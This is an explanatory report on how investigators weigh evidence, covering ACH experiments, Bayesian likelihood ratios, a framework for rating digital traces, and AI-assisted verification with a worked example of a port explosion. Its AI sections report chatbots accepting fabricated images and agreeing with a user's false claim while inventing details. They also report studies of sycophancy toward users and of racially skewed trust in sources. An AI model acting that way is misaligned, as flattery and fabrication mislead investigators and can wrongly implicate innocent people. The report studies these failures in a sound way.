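The six cases included three pairs that were identical except that the two answers were swapped, so a consistent person would give mirror-image probabilities. People using ACH were off by 22 percentage points on average, and the others by 18. This difference is small and only borderline significant, but a step-by-step procedure should have made people more consistent. ACH users also let uninformative reports affect their ratings. A claim they considered no better than a coin toss still had about a third of the effect of one they considered certain.

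### Tests for bias

Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for a theory one already prefers, so a test of accuracy may miss its main benefit. Otzipka and Volbert tested whether ACH reduces a related bias, the tendency of expert witnesses to favor the side that hires them. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous accusation of child sexual abuse. Each participant read a letter from the defense, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court, and about half then used ACH.

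The researchers scored the evidence that each participant found most compelling, from −1 (all of it undermined the accusation) to 1 (all of it supported the accusation). Without ACH, people working for the defense averaged −0.80 and those working for the alleged victim averaged −0.66. With ACH, the averages were −0.94 and −0.71. Which side people worked for affected what they found compelling, and ACH did not reduce that effect. The gap between the two sides was wider with ACH, but the increase could be due to chance.

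However, German courts already require these experts to test alternative hypotheses, so the comparison group also had a method. The experiment shows only that ACH added nothing to a looser version of the same idea. The participants' only training in ACH was the instructions in an online survey. The same researchers' 2025 experiment on legal proceedings found no improvement in how people searched for evidence or recognized which evidence was useful.

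The layout of the matrix may affect judgment. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 people, mostly students, a problem in which one answer looked best only to someone who counted supporting evidence and ignored contrary evidence. With the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, 62% chose that answer, compared with 67% of those who read the evidence as ordinary text. With the hypotheses in rows, only 39% did. This is one experiment about layout, not about ACH as a whole, but investigators can easily put the hypotheses in rows.

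In a second study, the researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets. Of the participants, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence. The bias that ACH is meant to correct may therefore be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. The nine people who relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, were the least likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Three did, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides.

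Many of the negative results come from an overlapping group of researchers, and two of the papers describe the same 50 analysts, so the results are not independent and should count for less than the number of papers suggests. But other teams have reached similar results. Besides the German experiments, Maegherman and colleagues tested 191 law students in 2021 and found that training in ACH made no difference to which questions they asked about a suspect or how guilty they thought the suspect was. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

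### The case for ACH

Defenders of ACH can object that real analysts do not receive neat lists of percentages. In 2010, members of an online forum suggested that researchers test the technique, but Heuer doubted that a good test was feasible. He wrote that if an experiment did not copy exactly how agencies used ACH, he would probably ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment". Mandel and Tetlock find this ironic because Heuer had warned analysts against trusting their preconceptions.

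Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was artificial, but see no reason why a technique that fails with clear evidence should succeed with unclear evidence. Their argument is convincing for the scoring rule, which discards supporting evidence whether or not anyone has measured it, but less convincing for the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses. The researchers supplied the four tribes, the two kinds of graffiti artist and the three explanations for the accusation, so none of these experiments could show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which is often the hard part of a real investigation. Investigators of the Al-Ahli hospital explosion, for example, argued over who had fired the projectile in the Al Jazeera clip before most of them considered that it might be unrelated to the explosion.

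The written record is another advantage. Heuer argued that a matrix can show exactly where analysts disagree, and that specialists in different subjects can each contribute to it. In the argument over Iraq's aluminum tubes, a shared table might have shown the head of the CIA months earlier that the government's nuclear experts disagreed with his analysts. Participants in the experiments worked alone, so the results do not test this benefit, but any clear written record would provide it. An investigator could keep the list of hypotheses and the table, replace the ratings with rough likelihoods, add a base rate and mark the items that share a source.

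Supporters can also cite a 2017 review of 12 structured techniques, in which Stephen Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues quote this conclusion and call it unwarranted. The earlier experiments were mostly very small, some had no proper control group, and almost none measured accuracy. In one of them, Lehner and colleagues (2008) divided 24 people among four conditions and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts. Coulthart's review also predates the larger experiments, so it doesn't take their results into account.

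The results are therefore evidence against the scoring rule and against any claim that ACH makes probability estimates more accurate. They do not show whether listing hypotheses and evidence in a table helps a team.

### Training analysts and correcting their numbers

Teaching analysts to use Bayes' rule has shown more promise. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a set of problems before and after brief instruction. They learned to draw trees of whole numbers, as one might divide 1,000 rumors into true and false ones. The share of analysts who consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%, and the analysts' probabilities also followed Bayes' rule more closely. The second test came immediately after the lesson, so it does not show how long the improvement lasted or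 whether it carried over to real cases.

An organization can also correct analysts' probability estimates after receiving them. In the experiment with the four tribes, the average error across all 50 analysts was 23 percentage points. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them total 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error to 15 points. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 9 points.

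That figure makes the method look better than it is. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have had an average error of about 14 points, less than the typical analyst's. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did, because the average of random numbers approaches 25% for each tribe. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers contained some real information. The result comes from a single problem, although earlier research also found that averaging helps.

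Most of the improvement came from averaging three people's estimates, which even a small newsroom could do. Each person should write down a number before hearing the others, or the estimates will not be independent. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, as in the debate over the house in Abbottabad.

Mandel and Tetlock recommend checking past estimates too. Agencies often warn analysts about overconfidence, but studies of intelligence forecasts have found underconfidence instead. If, hypothetically, events that analysts call 70% likely happen 85% of the time, their manager can read the next 70% as 85%. Without a record of past estimates, a general warning to be less confident could make underconfidence worse.

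Some American analysts have also made forecasts in a classified prediction market, where participants trade on what they expect to happen and can see the combined estimate. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that these forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019) questions whether the market outperformed conventional analysis and whether any advantage came from combining many people's opinions.

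### Rating digital traces

Before weighing a trace such as a domain registration, an investigator has to decide whether it is genuine and whom it points to. In 2026 the journalist Craig Silverman published a method for this, the Indicator Framework, in Indicator. He presents it as a step that should come before ACH, since an item cannot go into a matrix until the investigator knows its weaknesses and whether it depends on other items. An investigator asks three questions:

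- **Fidelity:** is the trace authentic as collected, or could someone have altered it on the way from its original source?
- **Specificity:** does it point to one particular person or group, or do many share it, and could someone have planted it?
- **Independence:** is it a separate line of evidence, or does it result from the same decision as other traces?

Silverman rates fidelity and specificity as high, medium or low. His main example is haaretz24[.]com, the forged copy of the Haaretz website whose registration named one of the newspaper's shareholders, Leonid Nevzlin. The name has high fidelity because anyone can check the official registry and see that whoever controlled the site almost certainly entered it. Its specificity is medium because registrars do not verify names. A screenshot of the same record from a stranger would have lower fidelity, and proof that Nevzlin controlled the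 site would raise the specificity to high. The site's IP address has high fidelity but low specificity because dozens of unrelated sites shared it.

These ratings correspond roughly to parts of the likelihood ratio. Low fidelity means somebody could have forged the record even if the hypothesis is false, which limits what the record can prove, just as possible fakery limits what a video can prove. Low specificity also raises the chance of seeing the trace if the hypothesis is false, because the trace is common or somebody planted it. Independence determines whether the investigator can multiply the ratios.

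But the same rating can cover very different likelihood ratios. Suppose, using invented figures, that Nevzlin would put his own name on 20% of the sites he registered. On an ordinary website, a stranger might enter Nevzlin's name 0.1% of the time, so finding it would have a likelihood ratio of 200. On a forged copy of Haaretz, where a shareholder's name makes the forgery more convincing, a stranger might enter it 10% of the time, so the ratio would be only 2. Silverman's starting rating is high fidelity and medium specificity in both cases, because he bases it on the type of trace.

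Specificity also combines a trace's strength as evidence with its usefulness as a lead. A planted name is weak evidence of who built the site, but it may be worth investigating because the investigator can call the person named. The framework does not include base rates, so the investigator still has to consider how likely the hypothesis was beforehand.

Silverman calls this a first version, asks readers for corrections and reports no test of it. Two investigators could disagree about what counts as "medium", just as ACH users can disagree about whether a piece of evidence scores −1 or −2. Researchers could test it by having several people rate the same traces from websites whose owners are known, then checking whether the raters agree and whether traces rated high point to the right owner more often than traces rated low.

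### What the Berkeley Protocol requires

The Berkeley Protocol, the manual for investigators of international crimes, deals mostly with procedure. Investigators should plan their work in writing, assess the risks to themselves and others, and keep several working hypotheses without favoring any. They verify an item by examining its source, technical data and content.

They should also record how they obtained each item. For a web page, this includes the address, when it was saved and by whom, and a digital fingerprint of the file. As with a signed video, the fingerprint can reveal later changes but does not show that the original was genuine.

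The protocol has no formula for turning evidence into a probability, so two investigators can follow it carefully and still disagree about how much a cancelled visit or a parked train proves. Because both have kept records, a third person can check whether they saw different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

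## How an AI-assisted investigation should weigh behavioral signals

Careful records let a third person see why two investigators disagree, but someone still has to find the signals and decide how much each one proves. AI models can do much of the finding but are less dependable at deciding what a signal proves, so an investigator who uses them needs to know which parts of the work to hand over.

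### Wide searches and confident guesses

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, most of which deal with collecting and analyzing material. A model can write search queries, pull names and places out of messy text, and combine sources in different formats. When it runs as an agent, it also chooses tools, reads the results and decides what to look up next. An agent could read a harbor notice in one language and a hospital announcement in another, then compare a ship's course with a year of its earlier voyages.

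The studies show much less about whether the results are right. More than twenty name fabricated answers as a concern, but only one measured how often an OSINT system produced them across its whole process. The rate was 4%, under favorable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Researchers have seldom studied how well models verify what they find, and they tested the agents only where nobody was trying to fool them. Results also depend on the type of test. GPT-4o scored 91% on one multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, while human experts averaged 72%. But when other researchers gave models the work that threat analysts do, no model described complex attackers well enough for an analyst to accept.

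Staff at WITNESS, writing for the Reuters Institute, describe testing chatbots on fabricated scenes. They generated a grainy night-time clip and labeled it as security footage from the Gaza border. ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings as the location and did not identify the clip as synthetic. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a generated picture of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. In another test, WITNESS used AI to restore the building in a photograph of a burned-out shopping center in Kut, Iraq, and added a timestamp from three months after the fire. Gemini cited the shadows as evidence that the time of day was right. It mentioned the fire only when the tester asked whether the building still looked like that.

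The wording of a question could also change the answer. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. When the tester claimed to have read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and made up supporting details.

WITNESS does not name the chatbot versions it tested, but at least one test dates from October 2025, so they were older than the models of late 2026. Newer models may well recognize the same fakes. But Grok made similar mistakes about Netanyahu's café video in March 2026, and asking neutral questions has no downside with any model.

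Current models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that it revised in October 2026. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rates, at about 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the earlier version of the test in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

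A model can know a great deal and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, which is reduced by wrong answers but not by refusals, was 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or more than half of the questions it didn't get right. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

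Suppose two models each know the answer to 60% of an investigator's questions. If one guesses wrong on 51% of the rest and the other on 4%, about 25% of the first model's answers will be wrong, compared with 3% of the second's. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which don't penalize wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. Its own test measures what models recall, so error rates may differ when they can search. An investigator can reduce the damage by asking for the document behind each answer and disregarding any answer without one.

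### Combining evidence and judging it

A model can go wrong by misjudging a single piece of evidence or by combining several pieces badly. These errors need different remedies, so it helps to know which is more common.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) was an early test of how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer questions with and without evidence. Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. On science questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence rose from 93% to 99% and its accuracy from 73% to 92%. Conflicting evidence had inconsistent effects. When GPT-3.5 received false working for math problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Irrelevant evidence should have changed nothing, but it lowered GPT-4o's confidence on the science questions to 86%. Both models are long out of date, so these results suggest errors to test for but are weak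 evidence of how often current models make them.

A model may also change its estimate to please the person using it. This is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be real evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the same question. One gives no opinion, one says that a named stranger believes in a certain outcome, and one says that the user does. If the model's estimate shifts more for the user than for the stranger, the extra shift is a sign of flattery.

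Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave an outcome about three times the odds when the person who believed in it was the user rather than a stranger. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the odds rose by only 7% to 12%, depending on how the researchers asked. (These figures treat the published log-odds as natural logarithms.) An estimate of 50% would rise to 76% with the first effect and to 52% or 53% with the second. The researchers did not test the largest models. Even a small effect is worth avoiding in an investigation, because the investigator's hunch usually rests on the same documents given to the model and adds no new evidence.

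The clearest separation of the two kinds of error comes from Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. Their models had to work out which of two urns a colored chip came from. One urn held mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model saw one chip itself and then heard another participant report the color of a second chip, which the model could not see. If *p* is the share of red chips in the red urn and *q* is the chance that the reporter tells the truth, a report of "red" has this likelihood ratio in favor of the red urn:

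(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*))

If, for example, *p* is 0.7, a red chip that the model sees directly has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. A report from someone who tells the truth 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8) has a ratio of 0.62/0.38, or 1.6. If *q* is 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence. The ratio can't exceed *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 4 for the 80% reporter, however different the urns are. The same limit applies to a source who says that a governor is ill or that a port has exploded.

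In nine of the ten model configurations, the final answers followed Bayes' rule to within rounding. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, often combined the evidence incorrectly. The serious errors came earlier, when the models estimated *q*, the probability that the reporter was telling the truth. The true rate was 80%, but the models were not given it. Many of them estimated exactly 0.5, which gives the report no weight. The smaller of two GPT-5.6 models, at high reasoning effort, did this for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Its other estimates were slightly higher for reporters described as Black, so an audit of those cases alone would have missed the problem.

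Obvious remedies made things worse. When the smaller GPT-5.6 model was warned that reports were not always accurate, it discarded 72% of those from reporters described as Black, up from 34%, and 37% of those from reporters described as white, up from 13%. When told to ignore the description, it discarded most reports from everyone. Scoring the model's trust over twelve rounds and showing it after each round whether the report had been true worked better. In four of five configurations, the gap between reporters described as Black and those described as white fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

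These were simple problems with known urns and only two pieces of evidence, so they don't show that models can combine fifty documents correctly. They suggest that people should check a model's view of each source before checking its arithmetic. An investigator can remove a witness's ethnicity from the text if it has no bearing on what the witness could see. If the source has a track record, the investigator should give the model that record rather than a general warning to be careful.

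### One item at a time, or the whole file

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models forecast better from the same evidence when they weigh each item separately. For comparison, a model read all the items together and wrote a forecast. In LEAP, the model sees only the question and a single item, rates how strongly the item supports each possible answer and labels its source. The base rate comes from historical data or from a separate request in which the model sees no evidence. Ordinary software then keeps one item from each source, turns the ratings into likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule. Anyone can delete an item and see how the forecast changes.

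LEAP raised the main forecasting score for all five models, by between 3.6 and 18.1 points out of 100. Plain accuracy rose less, by about 2 to 8 points. On a smaller set of questions, LEAP also reduced calibration error, the average gap between how confident the forecasts were and how often they were right. The error was 18 percentage points when the software read everything together and 9 with LEAP. Most of that improvement disappeared when the software didn't group reports by source and counted repeated reports as separate evidence, which raised the error to 16. Without a base rate, the error was 21, worse than reading everything together.

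Chen and colleagues used mostly smaller models and only English questions, and LEAP does not help find evidence. Weighing items in isolation also loses context. A model given only the traffic jam near Belgorod, without the radar image of the armored unit, would not have identified what the jam meant. Keeping only one item per source can also discard information, because dependent signals may still add something to one another.

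A gentler way to handle dependent evidence is to shrink it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, raises the combined likelihood ratio to a power α, called a tempering exponent, which usually lies between 0 and 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (LR₁ × LR₂ × …)^α

With α at 1, this is Bayes' rule for independent signals. With α at 0.35, two signals with likelihood ratios of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100^0.35, or about 5, instead of 100. This protects against counting overlapping evidence twice, but it discounts independent evidence just as much. If the two signals are independent, together they count for less than the 10 that either should count for alone.

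Murphy's results were also less encouraging than LEAP's. On 80 questions, the best version of the formula scored 65.7 on an index where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. The starting estimates alone scored 63.1. The formula's score is probably too high, because Murphy picked the exponent on the same 80 questions. The model scored 70.4 without the formula, when it updated a running probability by its own judgment alongside a written list of evidence for and against.

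When the model rated each search result without being given the earlier evidence, the best exponent α was 0.05, which amounts to ignoring the ratings. When it was given a summary of that evidence, the best α was 0.35 in most versions. This counts against LEAP's practice of isolating every item, although the two systems ask for ratings in different ways and only LEAP groups items by source.

A third system weighs items separately but lets the model take into account how they relate. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had models first calculate a base probability, for example from how much a share price usually moves. The model then multiplied the odds by a factor for each piece of news that the calculation had left out, after checking that no two pieces had the same underlying cause. With GPT-5.4, the average squared error on questions from the prediction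 market Polymarket was 0.123, compared with 0.134 for an agent that searched freely and weighed the evidence in prose. In a test on 37 events, dropping the check for shared causes made the forecasts worse, as did searching before choosing the calculation, even though that took twice as many searches.

Two of the three comparisons favor weighing items separately. The evidence for grouping items by cause is firmer, since it helped in both systems where it was tested. An investigator can group items this way and still compare the result with an overall judgment, which Murphy's results support. If the two differ widely, one of them omits something.

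All three systems forecast future events, and few of their sources had any reason to deceive a forecaster. Sources on a disputed bombing are more likely to have a reason to deceive an investigator.

An agent's answer also depends on which pages its search finds. Murphy ran one agent five times on whether an online atlas would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. The runs found different pages and gave widely different probabilities. Four missed that the site used old static maps, and the fifth, which accounted for this, gave 28%. The average was 57%, and the atlas did not adopt the name in time. Averaging several runs improved the scores overall, but a wide spread between runs is a reason to read what each one found.

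### A thousand signals

An agent that searches widely will also find many coincidences. Suppose there is a rumor that a port exploded last night, and an agent checks 1,000 signals around it, such as ships, trucks, flights and electricity use. It flags each signal that looks more unusual than it would on 99% of ordinary nights. Even if nothing happened, it will flag about 10 signals (1,000 × 0.01).

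If an AI agent checks 1,000 behavioral signals for evidence of an explosion at a port, and about ten look unusual by chance, a report that lists only those ten will look convincing even if there was no explosion. If there was an explosion and it disturbed five of the signals, the agent will flag about 15, and only a third of them will be related to it.

The agent should record everything it checked, so that the investigator can compare the number of flags with the number expected by chance. If the signals are independent, 18 or more flags would appear on fewer than 2% of ordinary nights. But a storm or a public holiday can disturb hundreds of signals at once, so even 40 flags may have an innocent cause.

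Testing each flag against new data is a better defense. If each of the ten spurious flags has a 1% chance of passing a second, independent test, an average of 0.1 will remain. The investigators of Navalny's poisoning did something similar when they looked up the officers' earlier trips.

### A procedure, tried on a port explosion

The procedure below keeps ACH's list of hypotheses and the Indicator Framework's questions about where a trace comes from, but replaces their ratings with rough likelihoods. The example and all its figures are invented.

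At 2:40 a.m. an anonymous account posts a video of a fireball over a port's fuel terminal. The port authority says the video is AI-generated and that the night was quiet. Ship-tracking data show that four tankers bound for the port turned away, and the city's main hospital has called in off-duty staff.

1. Fix the hypotheses. The investigators choose a large explosion, a smaller accident such as a fire or a leak, and no accident. If they only asked whether "something happened", almost any odd detail would seem to support it.
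2. Set a base rate before reading the evidence. From past rumors about ports, they settle on 5% for a large explosion, 15% for a smaller accident and 80% for none. A model can collect the past cases, in a session where it cannot see the video or the ship data.
3. Trace each signal to its origin. The first tanker turned at 2:15 a.m., before the video appeared, so its crew was not reacting to the video. The hospital called in staff at 3:30 a.m. and may have been.
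4. Estimate how likely each signal is under every hypothesis, using counts where they exist. In the tracking archive, four or more tankers turned away on 15 of the past 365 nights, or 4%.
5. Group dependent signals. All four tankers followed one radio message from the harbor, so they count as one signal.
6. Allow for planting. The port supplies a country at war, and the investigators think that a convincing fake would circulate 30% of the time without any accident. By the 1/f limit, the video's likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 3.3. Somebody could also broadcast false ship positions, so they raise the 4% to 5%.
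7. Record missing signals. A satellite that detects heat passed over at 4 a.m. and found nothing. Cloud can hide even a large fire, so they think this would happen after 40% of explosions.
8. Report a range, and say which assumptions it depends on.

| | Large explosion | Smaller accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Chance that the video appears | 60% | 30% | 30% |
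| Chance that four tankers turn away | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that the hospital calls in staff | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the satellite detects no heat | 40% | 70% | 98% |
| Probability after all the signals | 61% | 27% | 12% |

To get the last row, the investigators multiply the figures in each column and divide each product by the sum of the three products. The probability of any accident is 88%, but the probability of a large explosion is only 61%. Most of the change in the probabilities comes from the tankers. The video, which drew everyone's attention, only doubles the odds of a large explosion relative to no accident.

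The doubtful figures are in the last column. If the hospital was reacting to the video, the chance of its calling in staff without an accident might be 30% rather than 10%, which lowers the probability of a large explosion to 49%. If a hoaxer could easily have sent the tankers away, the 5% might be 15%, which also gives 49%. With both changes, the probability of a large explosion falls to 31% and that of any accident to 44%. The investigators should therefore report roughly 30% to 60% for a large explosion, and explain that the lower figure assumes that the radio message was a hoax and the hospital acted on a rumor.

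Investigators can also work out what to look for next. Another clip from the same account would hardly help, but a satellite photograph could. Suppose a clear one taken the next morning shows burned-out tanks. A photograph would show this after 90% of large explosions, 20% of smaller accidents and 0.5% of nights with neither (because someone altered the image, for example). The probability of a large explosion then rises to about 90%, whether it was 31% or 61% before, so the earlier disagreement matters much less. The remaining doubt is mainly whether the tanks exploded or burned.

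A model can help with most of these steps. It can search the archives for normal levels, suggest innocent explanations and list the signals that should be present. People should make the final decision on how far to trust each source, since the models in the urn experiments did that badly. A spreadsheet can do the multiplication. Palmieri and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which models collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verifying and reporting it.

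### Numbers that look too exact

A skeptic can fairly object that the investigators made up most of the figures in the table. Nobody knows, for example, whether a hospital calls in staff after 60% of explosions. Readers will take "61%" for a measurement once it appears in a headline.

Small errors are dangerous because they multiply. If an investigator gives four independent signals a ratio of 3 each and the true ratio is 2, the combined ratio is 81 when it should be 16. Models make errors of this kind. Cao and colleagues had a second model review GPT-5.4's adjustments for news about share prices. The reviewer judged that 73% of the adjustments went in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. When it judged the size wrong, it found that GPT-5.4 had overstated the effect of the news much more often than understated it. These percentages are rough because the reviewer was also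 a model and knew the outcomes.

An investigator who leaves out the numbers and writes that an explosion was "likely" has still guessed how often tankers turn away for other reasons, but readers can't see or correct that guess. A harbor pilot who knows that tankers turn away every week could point to the 5% in the table and explain why it is wrong.

The investigators can avoid most of the false precision by rounding the results and publishing both the low and high estimates. They should mark which figures come from counts, such as the 15 nights in the tracking archive, and which are judgments. If they can't say whether a signal is more likely with an explosion or without one, they should give it a ratio of 1. If they can't defend any range narrower than 5% to 95%, they don't yet know the answer.

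### When to hold back a conclusion or a name

How sure an investigator must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the benefit of publishing it if it is true, and *C* the harm if it is false. Publishing does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that a warning to keep windows shut against toxic smoke does nine times as much good if there was an explosion as it does harm if there was none. Investigators should then issue the warning if the probability of an explosion is above 10%, so 30% is enough. If a false report of a deadly explosion does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for publishing is 90%, and the investigators should wait for the satellite photograph. Nobody can measure these benefits and harms exactly, but comparing them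 explains why the same evidence can be strong enough to justify a warning but too weak to justify reporting the explosion as news.

The investigators should also withhold the conclusion if all their evidence comes from one source, or if a single unverified assumption determines which hypothesis the evidence favors. They can still publish what they have established, for example that four tankers turned away, the first 25 minutes before the video appeared. Claiming a cover-up would require further evidence, because the official who denied the explosion may not have known about it.

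Naming a person requires even more evidence. Suppose the probability of a large explosion has reached 90%, and if it happened, there is a 70% chance that the night supervisor caused it. The probability that the supervisor caused a large explosion is then 63%, so more than a third of accusations made on such evidence would fall on innocent people. Each of them would suffer serious harm that is hard to undo, while the public usually gains little from learning a name a week earlier.

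An investigator should keep a person's name private as long as the only evidence against them is a resemblance, a coincidence found by searching, or an AI model's answer that no document supports. Some models will produce a name without any basis for it, just as Grok generated a face for a masked agent. The evidence should connect the person to the act through records that the accuser did not create, and the person should have a chance to respond before publication.

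Investigators also need to protect witnesses. WITNESS warns that companies may store what users type into chatbots or upload to them. A hospital worker's message about the night of the explosion could identify its sender, so an investigator should remove identifying details before giving the message to a model, or use a model that runs on the investigator's own computer.
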